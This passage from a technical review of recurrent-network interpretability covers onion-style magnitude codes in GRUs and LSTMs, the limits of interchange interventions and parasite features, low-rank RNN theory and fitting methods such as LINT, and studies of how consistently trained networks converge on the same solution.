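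The scales can also shrink by a factor smaller than ten. If each is $\gamma$ times the one before, the scales of all later tokens add up to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the current one, which is less than the current scale when $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built a simple model with $\gamma = 0.4$ that adds tokens at shrinking scales while reading the sequence and subtracts them at the same scales while repeating it. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

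### Gates and feedback

A GRU can produce scales that shrink from one token to the next by using its update gate $g$, which blends a share $1-g$ of each new candidate into the old state. If the candidates depended only on the current token, and the shares for three tokens were 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the first token would have a final scale of 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.99 ≈ 0.81, the second about 0.089 and the third 0.01. With a constant share of 0.5, the scales would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token would have the largest scale and be output first.

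The gates of a 64-unit network fit this account because they close gradually and together as the sequence goes on. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of individual units close sharply at different times. Each group of units freezes while it holds a particular token, which gives each position its own subspace.

Feedback matters because the network has to know which token to subtract. Csordás and colleagues froze the 64-unit GRUs and trained several new decoders on their final states:

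| Decoder | Sequences decoded correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | 1% |
| Feedforward network | 4% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% |
| Decoder designed to peel layers | 97% |

Their conclusion that decoding without feedback is impossible is too strong, since the final state contains the whole sequence and a large enough network could do the peeling internally. But the results show that ordinary decoders fail, so a linear probe's poor accuracy is weak evidence that information is missing from a state.

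One proposed reason for the onion code is that the hidden state has too few dimensions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations (the paper gives 300), far more than the 64 dimensions available, while an onion code needs to distinguish only 30 directions. This can't be the full explanation, because the 64-unit GRUs without feedback also repeated the sequences almost perfectly using pair subspaces. The onion code seems to require both a small state and a decoder that receives its own outputs.

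### Why the onion intervention works on large networks

At 1,024 units the third intervention scores 0.94, although the gates and the DAS results suggest separate subspaces. It can score this high because $s_j$ has one entry per unit. Suppose one unit has $\gamma = 0.1$, another has $\gamma = 0.9$, and the other terms in their scales are the same or zero. The second unit's scale is 9 times the first's at position 1 and 6,561 times at position 4, so the edit changes direction as well as size. With many units that fade at different rates, the edit can approximate gates that close at different times.

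A high score for this intervention is therefore not enough to identify an onion. The case for one in the small networks also depends on the failure of both subspace interventions, the gates closing in step, and the need for feedback.

Csordás and colleagues name several limits. They tested only GRUs on one simple task, and the onion succeeded where other accounts failed only in the smallest networks. An onion gives access to its items in order or in reverse, but not in an arbitrary order. Numerical precision also limits its length. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while the 16-bit numbers they tried (bfloat16) are about 0.004 apart just below 1. A single unit with a value near 1 would lose that token. The networks still worked at this precision, perhaps because many units store the same information.

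### Features that need several dimensions

Onions are easy to confuse with features that need more than one dimension. For example, an angle $\theta$ stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ traces a circle in a plane. No single direction captures the angle, but an interchange intervention that copies both coordinates of the plane replaces the angle and nothing else. The ring-shaped memories for headings described earlier can work this way. In an onion, no such intervention can replace one position's token alone, because no subspace of any size contains only that token.

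*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example from a transformer. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, write each token's position into the network's activations. The magnitude of what they write correlates only weakly with position, at 0.31 or less. Position instead follows a smooth two-dimensional curve. This is evidence against a magnitude code for position itself in those heads, but it doesn't test how a transformer stores a list of items.

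### A spiral in an LSTM

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion account on an LSTM that repeats English words, phoneme by phoneme. They measured how much each new phoneme changes the LSTM's state and found that the change shrinks as the word goes on, as expected under the onion account. It doesn't shrink in untrained LSTMs, so training must have produced the effect.

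The directions didn't fit as well. The same phoneme pushes the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions but in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and also rotates by a fixed angle per position in each of many planes. They then edited one phoneme at a time and counted how often the network produced exactly the intended sequence:

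| Intervention | Real word to non-word | Non-word to real word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Subspace per adjacent pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

Adding the rotation to a scale that only decays raised accuracy on non-words from 0.64 to 0.72. Adding it to the onion's scale lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62, probably because that scale already changes direction across positions. When the original and the target were both real words, the onion and the spiral each succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the spiral's advantage appears only on harder edits.

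The LSTM result extends the evidence for magnitude codes to a second architecture and to a task with the regularities of real language, but it comes from a single trained network. Momeni and colleagues also found that responses in human auditory cortex change less with each successive phoneme in a word, but those recordings had too few repetitions to test for rotation.

### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

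Once an analyst allows nonlinear codes, it becomes hard to say which ones are too contrived to count. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map between states and variables, interchange interventions can match any algorithm to any network. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
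3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If every input leaves a unique state, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that identifies the two inputs behind a swap from their states and returns a state that gives the required output.

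In experiments, flexible maps worked even without the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences to complete, such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and the model must name the person Kristi gives it to. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a reversible neural network as the map, the interventions reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

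The same paper gives part of an answer, because the map failed on test sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger also co-authored the GRU study. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. They add that nobody has yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

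The onion map is much more constrained than the maps in the theorem. It has 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, or 2,176 numbers for a 64-unit network, about as many as the 2,016 free parameters of a 64-dimensional rotation. It is too small to be a lookup table for the roughly 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens, and Csordás and colleagues scored it on sequences outside the training set. A stricter test would leave certain combinations out of the intervention's training, such as token b in fifth place, and then try to write them into the state. If the code is an onion, b's vector learned from other positions and the fifth position's scale learned from other tokens should be enough to write that combination.

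*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the maps are restricted to linear ones. Suppose that one coordinate, $f$, is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no effect on the verb. Another coordinate, $s$, makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is −1 for every singular subject. An invertible linear change of coordinates gives $u = f$ and $v = s - f$. For a masculine singular subject, $u = -1$ and $v = 0$. Copying $u = 1$ from a feminine subject while keeping $v = 0$ gives $s = u + v = 1$, which makes the verb plural. One would then wrongly conclude that the network uses gender to control the verb's number.

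Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such "parasite features" in two language models. In Llama-3.1-8b, the map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition. But accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% when they removed the two dimensions involved, so the model hardly needed those dimensions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations alone can produce parasites under stricter conditions.

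The perfect DAS score at 1,024 units therefore needs support from other evidence, which the sharply closing gates provide. A further check would be to remove one position's subspace, after which the network should fail to repeat the token at that position but still repeat the others.

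## Deriving the dynamics from low-rank weights

A fixed-point analysis can show that a network stores a bit in two attractors, but it doesn't show which weights produce them. A network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, too many to inspect one by one. In a low-rank network, whose weight matrix is a sum of a few outer products, an analyst can derive the attractors directly from the weights.

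### From a weight matrix to one variable

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks whose weights are the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one. Without the random part, the simplest case has rank one:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\,m\,n^{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, and $m$ and $n$ are vectors with one entry per unit. (Many papers call this matrix $J$, which is easy to confuse with the Jacobian.) The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is $m_i n_j/N$, so $2N$ numbers fix all $N^2$ weights. Without input, the state follows

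$$\dot{h} = -h + m\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(h_j)\right)$$

The bracket is a single number, so the recurrent input always points along $m$. Any part of the state in another direction decays as $e^{-t}$, which leaves $h = \kappa m$ for some number $\kappa$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\phi(\kappa m_i)$$

Suppose that every entry of $m$ is 1 or −1, that $n = 2m$ and that $\phi$ is tanh. Since $\tanh(-\kappa) = -\tanh\kappa$, every unit contributes the same amount to the sum, and

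$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa$$

This equation has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at ±1.915, so the network stores one bit. It is the same memory as the one-unit memory with $w = 2$, but spread over $N$ units, and its units have the same firing rates of ±0.96 at the stable points.

The overlap $n \cdot m/N$ predicts this from the weights alone. The slope of the equation at zero is the overlap minus one, so zero becomes unstable when the overlap exceeds 1. The overlap is 2 in the example. With $n = 0.5m$ it would be 0.5, and all activity would decay.

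The theory also explains why single units can look very different even though the whole network follows one variable, $\kappa$. Unit $i$ receives the net input $\kappa m_i$, so if the entries of $m$ vary, the inputs can differ in size and sign across units.

### Inputs and random weights

A constant input $cm$ adds $c$ to the equation for $\kappa$. Once $c$ exceeds about 0.53, the negative stable state disappears, so the input sets the bit to positive if it lasts long enough. More generally, an input pattern affects $\kappa$ to the extent that it overlaps with $n$. If $m$ and $n$ are orthogonal, an input that overlaps with $n$ still produces a response along $m$, but the response fades when the input ends.

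An input can also act on $\kappa$ without pushing it. Suppose that half of the units with $m_i = 1$ receive an extra $v$ and the other half receive $-v$, and likewise for the units with $m_i = -1$. This pattern has no overlap with $n$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + \tanh(\kappa + v) + \tanh(\kappa - v)$$

With $v = 1.5$, the input moves the units onto flatter parts of the tanh curve, which weakens the feedback. Zero is then the only fixed point and it is stable, so the input erases the bit.

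Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic then add random weights of strength $g$. In a large network with only these weights, activity dies out when $g$ is below 1 and is chaotic when $g$ is above 1. Adding them to a rank-one structure spreads activity into the other $N-1$ directions and reduces $\kappa$. When the random and rank-one parts are about equally strong, activity can fluctuate chaotically around either of two average patterns, so the network still stores a bit. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit flip-flop network has this general form, with random weights plus a rank-three matrix that FORCE training added.

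### What higher rank adds

Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, extend the derivation to $R$ outer products. The state is then a combination of $R$ vectors, $h = \sum_r \kappa_r m^{(r)}$, and without input

$$\dot{\kappa}_r = -\kappa_r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i^{(r)}\,\phi\Big(\sum_s \kappa_s m_i^{(s)}\Big)$$

The overlaps between the $n$ vectors and the $m$ vectors form an $R \times R$ matrix that has exactly the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W$, for any number of units. The stability of the zero state in a rank-two network of 1,000 units therefore depends on four overlaps.

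If the entries of all the vectors come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the network is very large, these eigenvalues also determine the long-run behaviour:

| Eigenvalues with the largest real part | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| real part below 1 | activity decays to zero |
| one real eigenvalue above 1 | two stable fixed points of opposite sign |
| a complex pair $\sigma \pm i\sigma_\omega$ with $\sigma$ above 1 | a limit cycle |
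| two equal real eigenvalues above 1, with independent eigenvectors | a ring of fixed points |

On the limit cycle, the units' average slope settles at $1/\sigma$, the value at which growth and decay cancel. This slope also scales the rotation, so the state turns by $\sigma_\omega/\sigma$ radians per time constant. For example, eigenvalues of $1.6 \pm 0.8i$ give a period of about 12.6 time constants.

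The ring of fixed points exists only in the limit of infinitely many units. In a finite network, chance correlations between the vectors make the two eigenvalues slightly different. Beiran and colleagues found that two stable fixed points usually remain, on a ring along which the state drifts slowly. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.9 instead of 2 and 2, and their eigenvectors are orthogonal, the linearized dynamics at the stable points have an eigenvalue of $-1 + 1.9/2 = -0.05$ along the ring. A stored angle near one of these points then drifts towards it with a time constant of 20.

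### What several populations add

With a single Gaussian distribution, raising the rank never gives more than two stable fixed points. Smaller real eigenvalues above 1 only add saddles. A three-bit memory needs eight stable states, so a purely low-rank network that stores three bits must have more structure in its weights than a single Gaussian provides. For example, three separate one-bit networks form a rank-three network whose units fall into three groups that use different vectors.

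Beiran and colleagues call such groups populations. Each population has its own Gaussian distribution of entries, and two populations are enough to give a rank-one network three stable states. Suppose that half of the units have $m_i = \pm 5$ and $n_i = \mp 2$, and the other half have $m_i = \pm 1$ and $n_i = \pm 8$. Then

$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa - \tanh(5\kappa) + 4\tanh\kappa$$

Near zero, negative feedback from the first half outweighs positive feedback from the second, so zero is stable. The first half saturates at small values of $\kappa$, so beyond about ±0.32 the positive feedback is stronger and moves $\kappa$ to ±2.98. The network can therefore store three values with a single variable.

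With enough populations, a rank-$R$ network can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region. Beiran and colleagues prove this for any $\phi$ that is not a polynomial, provided the target's velocity is bounded and piecewise continuous. The theorem doesn't specify how many populations are enough. An analyst can therefore learn from a network's rank how many variables to look for, but little about what those variables do.

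Populations can also explain how a cue selects one of two inputs. In the task of Mante and colleagues, the trained network's selection vector rotated between contexts while the direction of its line attractor hardly changed. Linearizing a rank-one network in terms of net inputs shows how this can happen. The recurrent matrix becomes

$$WD = \frac{1}{N}\,m\,(Dn)^T$$

where $D$ again holds the units' slopes. The right eigenvector is $m$ whatever the cue does. The left eigenvector is $Dn$, so a cue that changes the slopes rotates it without changing any weights.

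For example, suppose motion enters $\kappa$ only through population A and colour only through population B. If the motion cue adds 2 to the net input of every unit in B, their slope falls from 1 to about 0.07, and colour's effect on $\kappa$ falls by 93%. The colour cue does the same to A. A third population that neither cue affects can supply the feedback that maintains the running total.

Dubreuil and colleagues reported in 2022 that low-rank networks trained on this task use two populations, and that the cues change the slopes of these populations in this way. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic describe that result in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* and look for the same mechanism in networks trained without a constraint on rank.

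### Low-rank changes in full-rank networks

Most trained networks start from random weights, and their weight matrices have full rank. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) separated the final weights into the initial weights $W_0$ and the changes $\Delta W$ due to training. They trained 256-unit tanh networks on a two-bit flip-flop, context-dependent integration and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. Training could change every weight.

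They then replaced $\Delta W$ with its best approximation of rank $R$. This approximation keeps only the $R$ largest terms of the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of outer products ordered by size. The loss fell below 5% of its initial value at a rank between 2 and 10 on all three tasks. In networks that started with no recurrent weights, it fell to about zero at rank 2 for the flip-flop, 4 for integration and 6 for the comparison.

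A linear network with one input vector and one readout vector shows where the low rank comes from. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first training step adds a multiple of the outer product of the readout and input vectors. Later steps only recombine these two vectors, so the rank of $\Delta W$ never exceeds two, however many units the network has.

Analysing $\Delta W$ alone would be a mistake, though. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $W_0$ and kept $\Delta W$, performance got much worse unless the initial weights were very weak. Training had adapted $\Delta W$ to the particular random weights in $W_0$. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic assume that the random and low-rank parts are uncorrelated, so their formulas don't apply directly to such a network.

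Truncating the full matrix doesn't solve the problem either. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues kept the largest terms of $W$ in 100-unit networks. An example network for context-dependent integration needed 88 terms to match its original performance, and one for generating sine waves needed 86. Performance also jumped up and down as they added terms. In one network, adding the 61st term slightly changed the dynamics near the starting state, which sent trials that should have ended in one choice to the other.

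### Fitting a low-rank network to the activity

Valente and colleagues fit a new low-rank network to the activity of the original network instead of simplifying its weights. Their method, LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories), gives each unit in the original network a matching unit in the new one. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors $m^{(r)}$ and $n^{(r)}$ and the input weights until the firing rates of matching units agree. The analyst repeats this with increasing rank until the fit stops improving.

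They first tested LINT on 512-unit networks whose low-rank weights they knew. On context-dependent integration, the fitted firing rates had an $R^2$ of 0.91, but the correlation between the fitted and true weights was only 0.57. Parts of $n$ that are orthogonal to the input vectors and to $m$ have almost no effect on a large Gaussian network, so LINT can't recover them. With those parts removed from both matrices, the correlation was 0.99. On a task of judging whether two stimuli match, the correlation was only 0.63 even after this correction.

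LINT needed only rank one to reproduce the activity of full-rank networks on context-dependent integration, and rank two on the matching task. On a third task, in which the network had to report the item presented $K$ steps earlier, the rank LINT needed grew linearly with $K$. *JEDI* also constrains the rank when it fits networks to recordings, because many different weight matrices can produce the same activity.

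The best evidence for LINT comes from silencing units. Valente and colleagues clustered the fitted weights for context-dependent integration and found two populations, and the cues changed the slopes of these populations in opposite directions. Silencing either population in the fitted network impaired performance in only one context. Silencing the corresponding units in the original full-rank network had the same effect, even though the two populations were not apparent in that network's weights.

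They also fitted LINT to the recordings of Mante and colleagues. Rank-one networks predicted activity in conditions left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.66 for one monkey and 0.57 for the other. This is weaker evidence about the brain, because the fit assumes that the choice signal arises within the recorded area, and because nobody has tested the predicted effects of silencing neurons in the monkeys.

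### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues keep the original weights but rank their dimensions by how much they affect the dynamics. For a direction $a$ of length one, they remove everything that the recurrent weights send along it:

$$\hat{W} = W - a\,(a^{T}W)$$

They then take a state that the network visits and measure how far the removal moves the next state. The direction with the largest effect is the first operative dimension at that state. They repeat this at more than 100 states along the average trajectories, weight each direction by its effect, and combine the weighted directions with a singular value decomposition. A similar procedure finds directions in the activity that the weights read from.

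Across 20 networks per task, 15 output directions or 27 input directions were enough to match the original performance on context-dependent integration. Sine-wave generation needed 29 output directions or 41 input directions.

The result for output directions is not very surprising, because the recurrent input at a single state is one vector, $W\phi(h)$, and removing that vector's direction changes the next state most. The output dimensions are therefore the main directions of recurrent input along the trajectories, and there are few of them because the activity is low-dimensional. They reproduce the network at the states Krause and colleagues sampled but may fail elsewhere. Dimensions computed from random states worked much worse.

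Operative dimensions found by sampling each context separately overlapped only weakly between contexts, and weights rebuilt from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other. The dimensions for the two choices overlapped much more. This fits the earlier finding that each context has its own line attractor, with both choices on it.

The methods disagree widely about how many dimensions context-dependent integration needs:

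| Method | Dimensions needed |
| --- | --- |
| Truncating the full weights (Krause and colleagues) | 88 of 100 |
| Operative output dimensions (Krause and colleagues) | 15 |
| Truncating the full weights (Valente and colleagues) | 4 or 5 |
| Truncating the training changes, no initial weights (Schuessler and colleagues) | 4 |
| Fitting with LINT (Valente and colleagues) | 1 |

The networks and standards of accuracy differ, and Valente and colleagues needed a much higher rank when they truncated networks trained with other settings. But the methods also measure different things. LINT is used to find the simplest network that behaves like the original, while truncation shows how much of the original matrix can be removed before that network fails. The rank of a solution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

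### When small singular values matter

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, argue that low-rank accounts miss part of the computation. They used rewards to train a 512-unit ReLU network to move along a track and stop in a target zone. On half of the trials the zone is unmarked, so the network must track its position by integrating its speed over time.

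With only the five largest terms of its recurrent weights, the network still earned more than 75% of the rewards. It needed at least 224 terms to earn more than 99%, and more than 128 to stop accurately at speeds outside the training range. Hawes and Nolan traced the need for the smaller terms to error correction. The two largest terms track position, but a sudden change of speed makes their estimate slightly wrong. In the full network, weak inputs from the smaller terms correct the estimate one step later. When only the two largest terms were kept, the error remained. The full network earned no rewards on unsignalled trials when either of the two largest terms stopped receiving inputs from the smaller ones.

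These experiments show that the small terms matter in this network, but not that the task needs high-rank weights. In another experiment, Hawes and Nolan projected the activity onto its first 15 principal components at every step, and the network still earned more than 99% of the rewards at the training speeds. Apart from a constant input, this is equivalent to running the network with a recurrent matrix of rank 15 or less. New speeds required more than 35 components, which is still far fewer than truncation suggests. A low-rank model fitted only to ordinary trials could easily miss the corrections, so it's worth testing one on inputs outside the training range.

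### Directions that the network suppresses

It's tempting to look for low-rank structure in the directions where activity varies most. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, show that it can lie where activity varies least. Their main example is a linear network with weights $c\,uu^T$ plus a weaker random matrix, where $u$ has length one and $c = -10$. Without the random part, the response to a constant input of size 1 along $u$ satisfies

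$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + c\kappa + 1$$

and settles at $1/(1-c) = 1/11$. An input of the same size in an orthogonal direction produces a response of size 1. With the random part included, the response to a random input was more than 11 times larger than the response along $u$. When the input varied in all directions, activity varied 132 times less along $u$ than along a random direction. PCA would therefore put the network's main structure last.

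Wan and Rosenbaum call this low-rank suppression. It occurs only when the low-rank part is much stronger than the rest of the weights and the network stays near a stable fixed point. A large positive $c$ would make the linear network unstable, so $c$ has to be negative if this term is strong. With $c = 0.9$, the network would amplify the input tenfold instead of suppressing it. The memories and integrators above have moderate positive overlaps, so they need not show suppression.

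### Structure that appears only during learning

Some properties of the weights don't affect a network's current output but do affect how it learns. For example, suppose a single linear unit multiplies its input by an input weight $a$ and a readout weight $b$. The pairs $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$ give the same output. But small gradient steps change the product $ab$ at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second unit starts learning about 50 times faster.

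Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analyze rank-one networks. These networks have four vectors: one for the input, two for the recurrent weights and one for the readout. The vectors' lengths and the overlaps between them give ten numbers. In a linear network, four of these determine the output, and the other six affect only learning. They built two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in the others. The two gave the same outputs, even with noisy inputs, but when training began, only one network's error plateaued.

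In their nonlinear networks, three of the six hidden numbers also affect the output, because they change the units' slopes. The other three can retain traces of earlier training. Ger and Barak trained ten pairs of identical networks, one of each pair on a flip-flop and the other on integration, and then trained both on the same third task. Even with a little noise added to the numbers, a classifier could identify each network's first task from the hidden numbers, but it performed at chance when given the numbers that determine the output.

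These results assume that training adjusts the four vectors directly, and the nonlinear theory also assumes that their entries stay roughly Gaussian. Under these assumptions, even a complete account of a network's current dynamics may not be enough to predict how it will respond to further training.

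## Checking whether other networks learn the same solution

Analysing one trained network shows how that network does its task, but another network with the same training may do it differently. Training constrains only the outputs, and every run starts from different random weights.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, give an example with only two units. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at a fixed later time. What it does before and afterwards doesn't affect the error. In a linear version of the task with two steps, all of these weight matrices are perfect solutions:

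| Rows of the weight matrix | State after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) | stays at the target |
| (0, 0), (2, ½) | (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, ½) | decays to zero |
| (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1), (−0.71, 0.71) | rotates forever |

The task does not require a fixed point, though someone who analysed only the first network might conclude that it does. The state after the first step can be any point $(p, q)$ with $q \neq 0$, and each choice gives a different solution. These solutions form two continuous families, one with positive $q$ and one with negative $q$. Small training steps can't take a network from one family to the other without raising the error, so the starting weights affect which family it ends up in.

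Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 nonlinear networks on a continuous-time version. Some reached a stable fixed point near the target, some followed a limit cycle near it, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

### A survey of 2,880 networks per task

The best evidence that networks converge on one solution comes from Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They varied the architecture (vanilla, GRU, LSTM or a simpler gated network), the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the number of units (64, 128 or 256) and the penalty on large weights (four strengths). They trained each of these 96 configurations from 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration. They left LSTMs with ReLU units out of the sine-wave task because those networks didn't learn it well.

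The geometry of the states depended strongly on the network's design. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. On all three tasks, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. On the integration task, trained ReLU networks were more similar on average to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks.

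The fixed points varied much less than the geometry. For the flip-flop task, the researchers represented each network as a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network slightly away from each point 100 times and recorded where it went. Across architectures and activation functions, these graphs were much more alike than the geometry was.

On the sine-wave task, all the architectures used the same mechanism as Sussillo and Barak's network, but differed slightly in how closely the unstable mode's rotation matched the target frequency.

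All the architectures integrated along an approximate line attractor, but they used different numbers of modes. When the researchers removed modes from the linearized system one at a time, they found that vanilla networks integrated with a single mode. Gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the integration over more modes. The networks also clustered by activation function in how their points were arranged along the line.

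Flip-flop graphs can be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues dropped the networks with an unusual number, which were under 10% of the total. That could be as many as 287 networks, and they are the ones most likely to have a different mechanism. The flip-flop network of 2013 had 26 fixed points, none with two or three unstable dimensions, while the survey's example network has saddles with one, two and three unstable dimensions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues would have dropped the 2013 network unless 26 was the usual number of fixed points.

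### Different solutions from the same settings

Turner and colleagues found much more diversity on other tasks. They trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks, with 20 to 50 units and otherwise identical settings. In interval reproduction, two pulses arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to wait the same interval again before responding.

One network times both intervals along a single path that ends in the response. The first pulse puts the state 50 steps from the end. If the second pulse comes 30 steps later, the state is 20 steps from the end, and the pulse moves it back to 30 steps from the end. Another network uses separate parts of state space for the two intervals. Withholding the second pulse distinguishes the two networks, because the first still responds while the second goes round a limit cycle.

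On a task that requires comparing two pulses separated by a delay, one network stored the size of the first pulse in slow points and another stored it in limit cycles. Both performed well on the training trials. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of the second network began to oscillate.

Turner and colleagues counted the kinds of solution by reducing each network to a graph that groups states with the same output and the same responses to past and future inputs. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks on interval reproduction. A classifier could predict a network's graph from its activity on training trials better than chance, but it confused two types that differ only after the response. Activity on training trials may therefore not be enough to identify a network's solution.

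The architecture affected the results too. The most common solution among GRUs didn't occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks.

These findings don't directly contradict the survey. Turner and colleagues also tested context-dependent integration and found that solutions to that task differed only in degree, not in kind. They conjecture that the survey's tasks produce more uniform solutions because those tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own require one only at the end.

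This is plausible, since an output that must always show the memory constrains the state throughout the trial, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on MemoryPro, a task in which a network sees an angle and reports it after a delay. The networks consistently stored the angle on a ring attractor, even though they didn't have to report it during the delay.

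Networks trained on the same task can also share some features and differ in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes 20 networks that learned to switch between four rhythms. In every run, a largely separate population of units produced the slowest rhythm, but the overlap between the populations for the other three varied. The switching mechanism also varied. Networks could change which units were most active, shift the average activity so that the state circled a different unstable fixed point, or change the units' relative timing so that some frequencies cancelled in the output.

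### What makes solutions more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what controls this diversity, which they call solution degeneracy. They trained 50 vanilla networks under each of 68 conditions, or 3,400 in total. The four tasks were the flip-flop, delayed comparison, sine-wave generation and tracking a position from velocity. They trained all the networks on a given task to the same error threshold.

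They measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they took the standard deviation of the networks' errors when trials or delays were twice as long as in training. For dynamics, they fitted a linear model to each network's activity and averaged the distances between pairs of models. For weights, they compared the recurrent matrices after reordering the units to make each pair of matrices as similar as possible.

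| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Huang and colleagues summarize these effects by direction, not size. The scale of the dynamical distance depends on the method's settings, so a change of 0.1 could mean different things on different tasks. As a baseline, they found that two samples of activity from the same network differed about a tenth as much as two networks trained from different seeds.

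Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random features. Stronger feature learning moves the weights further from their random starting values, so the weights of different networks end up further apart. The networks' dynamics, however, become better adapted to the task and more alike. Behaviour also becomes more variable across networks, and Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting to the training trials is the cause. Harder tasks also cause stronger feature learning, which helps explain why they increase the differences in weights.

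Adding units may not be enough to make the networks' solutions agree. When Huang and colleagues tested the effect of network size, they scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning about equally strong at every size. With ordinary scaling, the widest flip-flop networks learned weaker features and their dynamics became more varied.

The average distance between networks doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. Fifty networks with slightly different fixed points could have the same average as a set of 25 with fixed points and 25 with limit cycles. An analyst still has to look for clusters and examine networks from each.

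In a summary of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, regularization or harder tasks to find shared mechanisms, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning to study differences between individual networks. But if researchers choose settings that make networks agree, the agreement is weaker evidence that the task itself determines the mechanism.

### Penalizing the usual solution

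Training many networks reveals only the solutions that ordinary training tends to find. Qian and Pehlevan looked for others by penalizing similarity to a network they had already trained. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the task error, the new network minimizes, apart from a small stabilizing term,

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\left(1 - \min_M \frac{|R_{new}M - R_{old}|^2}{|R_{old}|^2}\right)$$

The matrices $R_{new}$ and $R_{old}$ contain the two networks' firing rates on the same trials, with one row per moment and one column per unit. The matrix $M$ is the best linear map from the new activity to the old. The bracket is 1 if the new activity predicts the old perfectly and 0 if it predicts none of it. Qian and Pehlevan first remove the activity the readout uses, because two networks with the same correct outputs must share that part.

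Qian and Pehlevan's penalty measures how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's, so it would still detect the old solution if the new network kept it and added a lot of irrelevant activity. If the penalty measured the reverse, it would be small in that case, because the old network's activity couldn't predict the added activity.

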